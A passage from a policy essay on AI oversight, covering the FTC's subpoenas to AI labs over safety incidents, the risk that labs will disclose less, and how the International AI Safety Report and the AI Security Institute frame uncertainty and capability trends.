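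The current example is an inquiry by the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which relies on older consumer protection law. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reported that the agency began the inquiry that summer and confirmed the subpoenas in mid-October. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026), the agency demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives later that month and said people at other AI companies had received similar demands. Anthropic said the inquiry could lead to significant costs and change how it designs its models.

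A subpoena is a demand for evidence, not a finding that anyone broke the law. But the FTC is a more serious threat to a careless publisher than SB 53 is. Under the FTC's long-standing policy, a claim can be deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something important, even if the company meant no harm. Good faith is therefore a weaker defence under that policy than under SB 53. A lab that tells the public its safeguards are strong, while its incident logs contain evidence to the contrary, may now have to show those logs to investigators.

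The inquiry may also lead labs to disclose less. Anthropic's August report disclosed incidents that it had no obvious legal duty to publish. If other companies conclude that such disclosures lead to subpoenas, they will leave similar incidents out of their reports, and their staff may stop writing down their doubts. Nobody has shown that the report prompted the inquiry or that any lab has reacted this way. The FTC could discourage this reaction by treating labs that voluntarily disclose problems more leniently than those that hide them.

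### Governments as forecasters

Governments also publish risk assessments. The British government commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which reviews research on what AI can do, the risks and the possible safeguards. More than 30 countries and international organisations are involved, and the secretariat is in the AI Security Institute. Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the report, also led one of the working groups that wrote the EU code. The report, the institute and the code share people and evidence, so agreement among them is not fully independent confirmation.

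The report mostly expresses uncertainty in words. According to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*, the 2026 edition finds that AI can produce laboratory instructions and help troubleshoot experiments, but that there is substantial uncertainty about how much this raises the real risk of biological and chemical attacks, because making such weapons involves practical barriers. Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial with novices supports that caution, at least for models from mid-2025.

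The International AI Safety Report describes rival positions when experts disagree. Its first full edition, in January 2025, reported that some experts considered a loss of control over AI implausible, some thought it likely, and others saw it as a modest risk that deserved attention because of its severity. This is fair to the experts, but a minister can't tell from it how many hold each view. Surveying the contributors and publishing the distribution of their probability estimates would be more useful and would not force anyone to agree.

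The same edition said that AI's abilities could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly in the coming months and years. Almost any outcome fits that projection, so the fast progress since then doesn't show that it was accurate. The edition also dated quickly. The contributors finished writing in early December 2024, and before the report came out OpenAI announced much better test results from a new model, o3, which Bengio had to cover in an added note. The report's organisers have since published shorter updates between the annual editions.

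Those updates are easier to check when they report counts. The second *International AI Safety Report* (2025) update, published in November, found that the number of companies with safety frameworks had more than doubled during 2025, to at least 12. But the number of frameworks reveals little about risk, since a framework describes what a company intends to do.

The AI Security Institute's December 2025 overview came closer to a testable forecast. It reported that the length of cybersecurity tasks AI could complete without help, measured by how long they would take a human expert, was doubling roughly every eight months. The institute presented this as a trend in its test results and did not promise that it would continue, but an official who extended it for a year would have expected AI to complete tasks nearly three times as long by December 2026. If the institute stated such projections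 itself, with a range, and published the result a year later, people could better judge warnings like the one its directors sent to Burnham.
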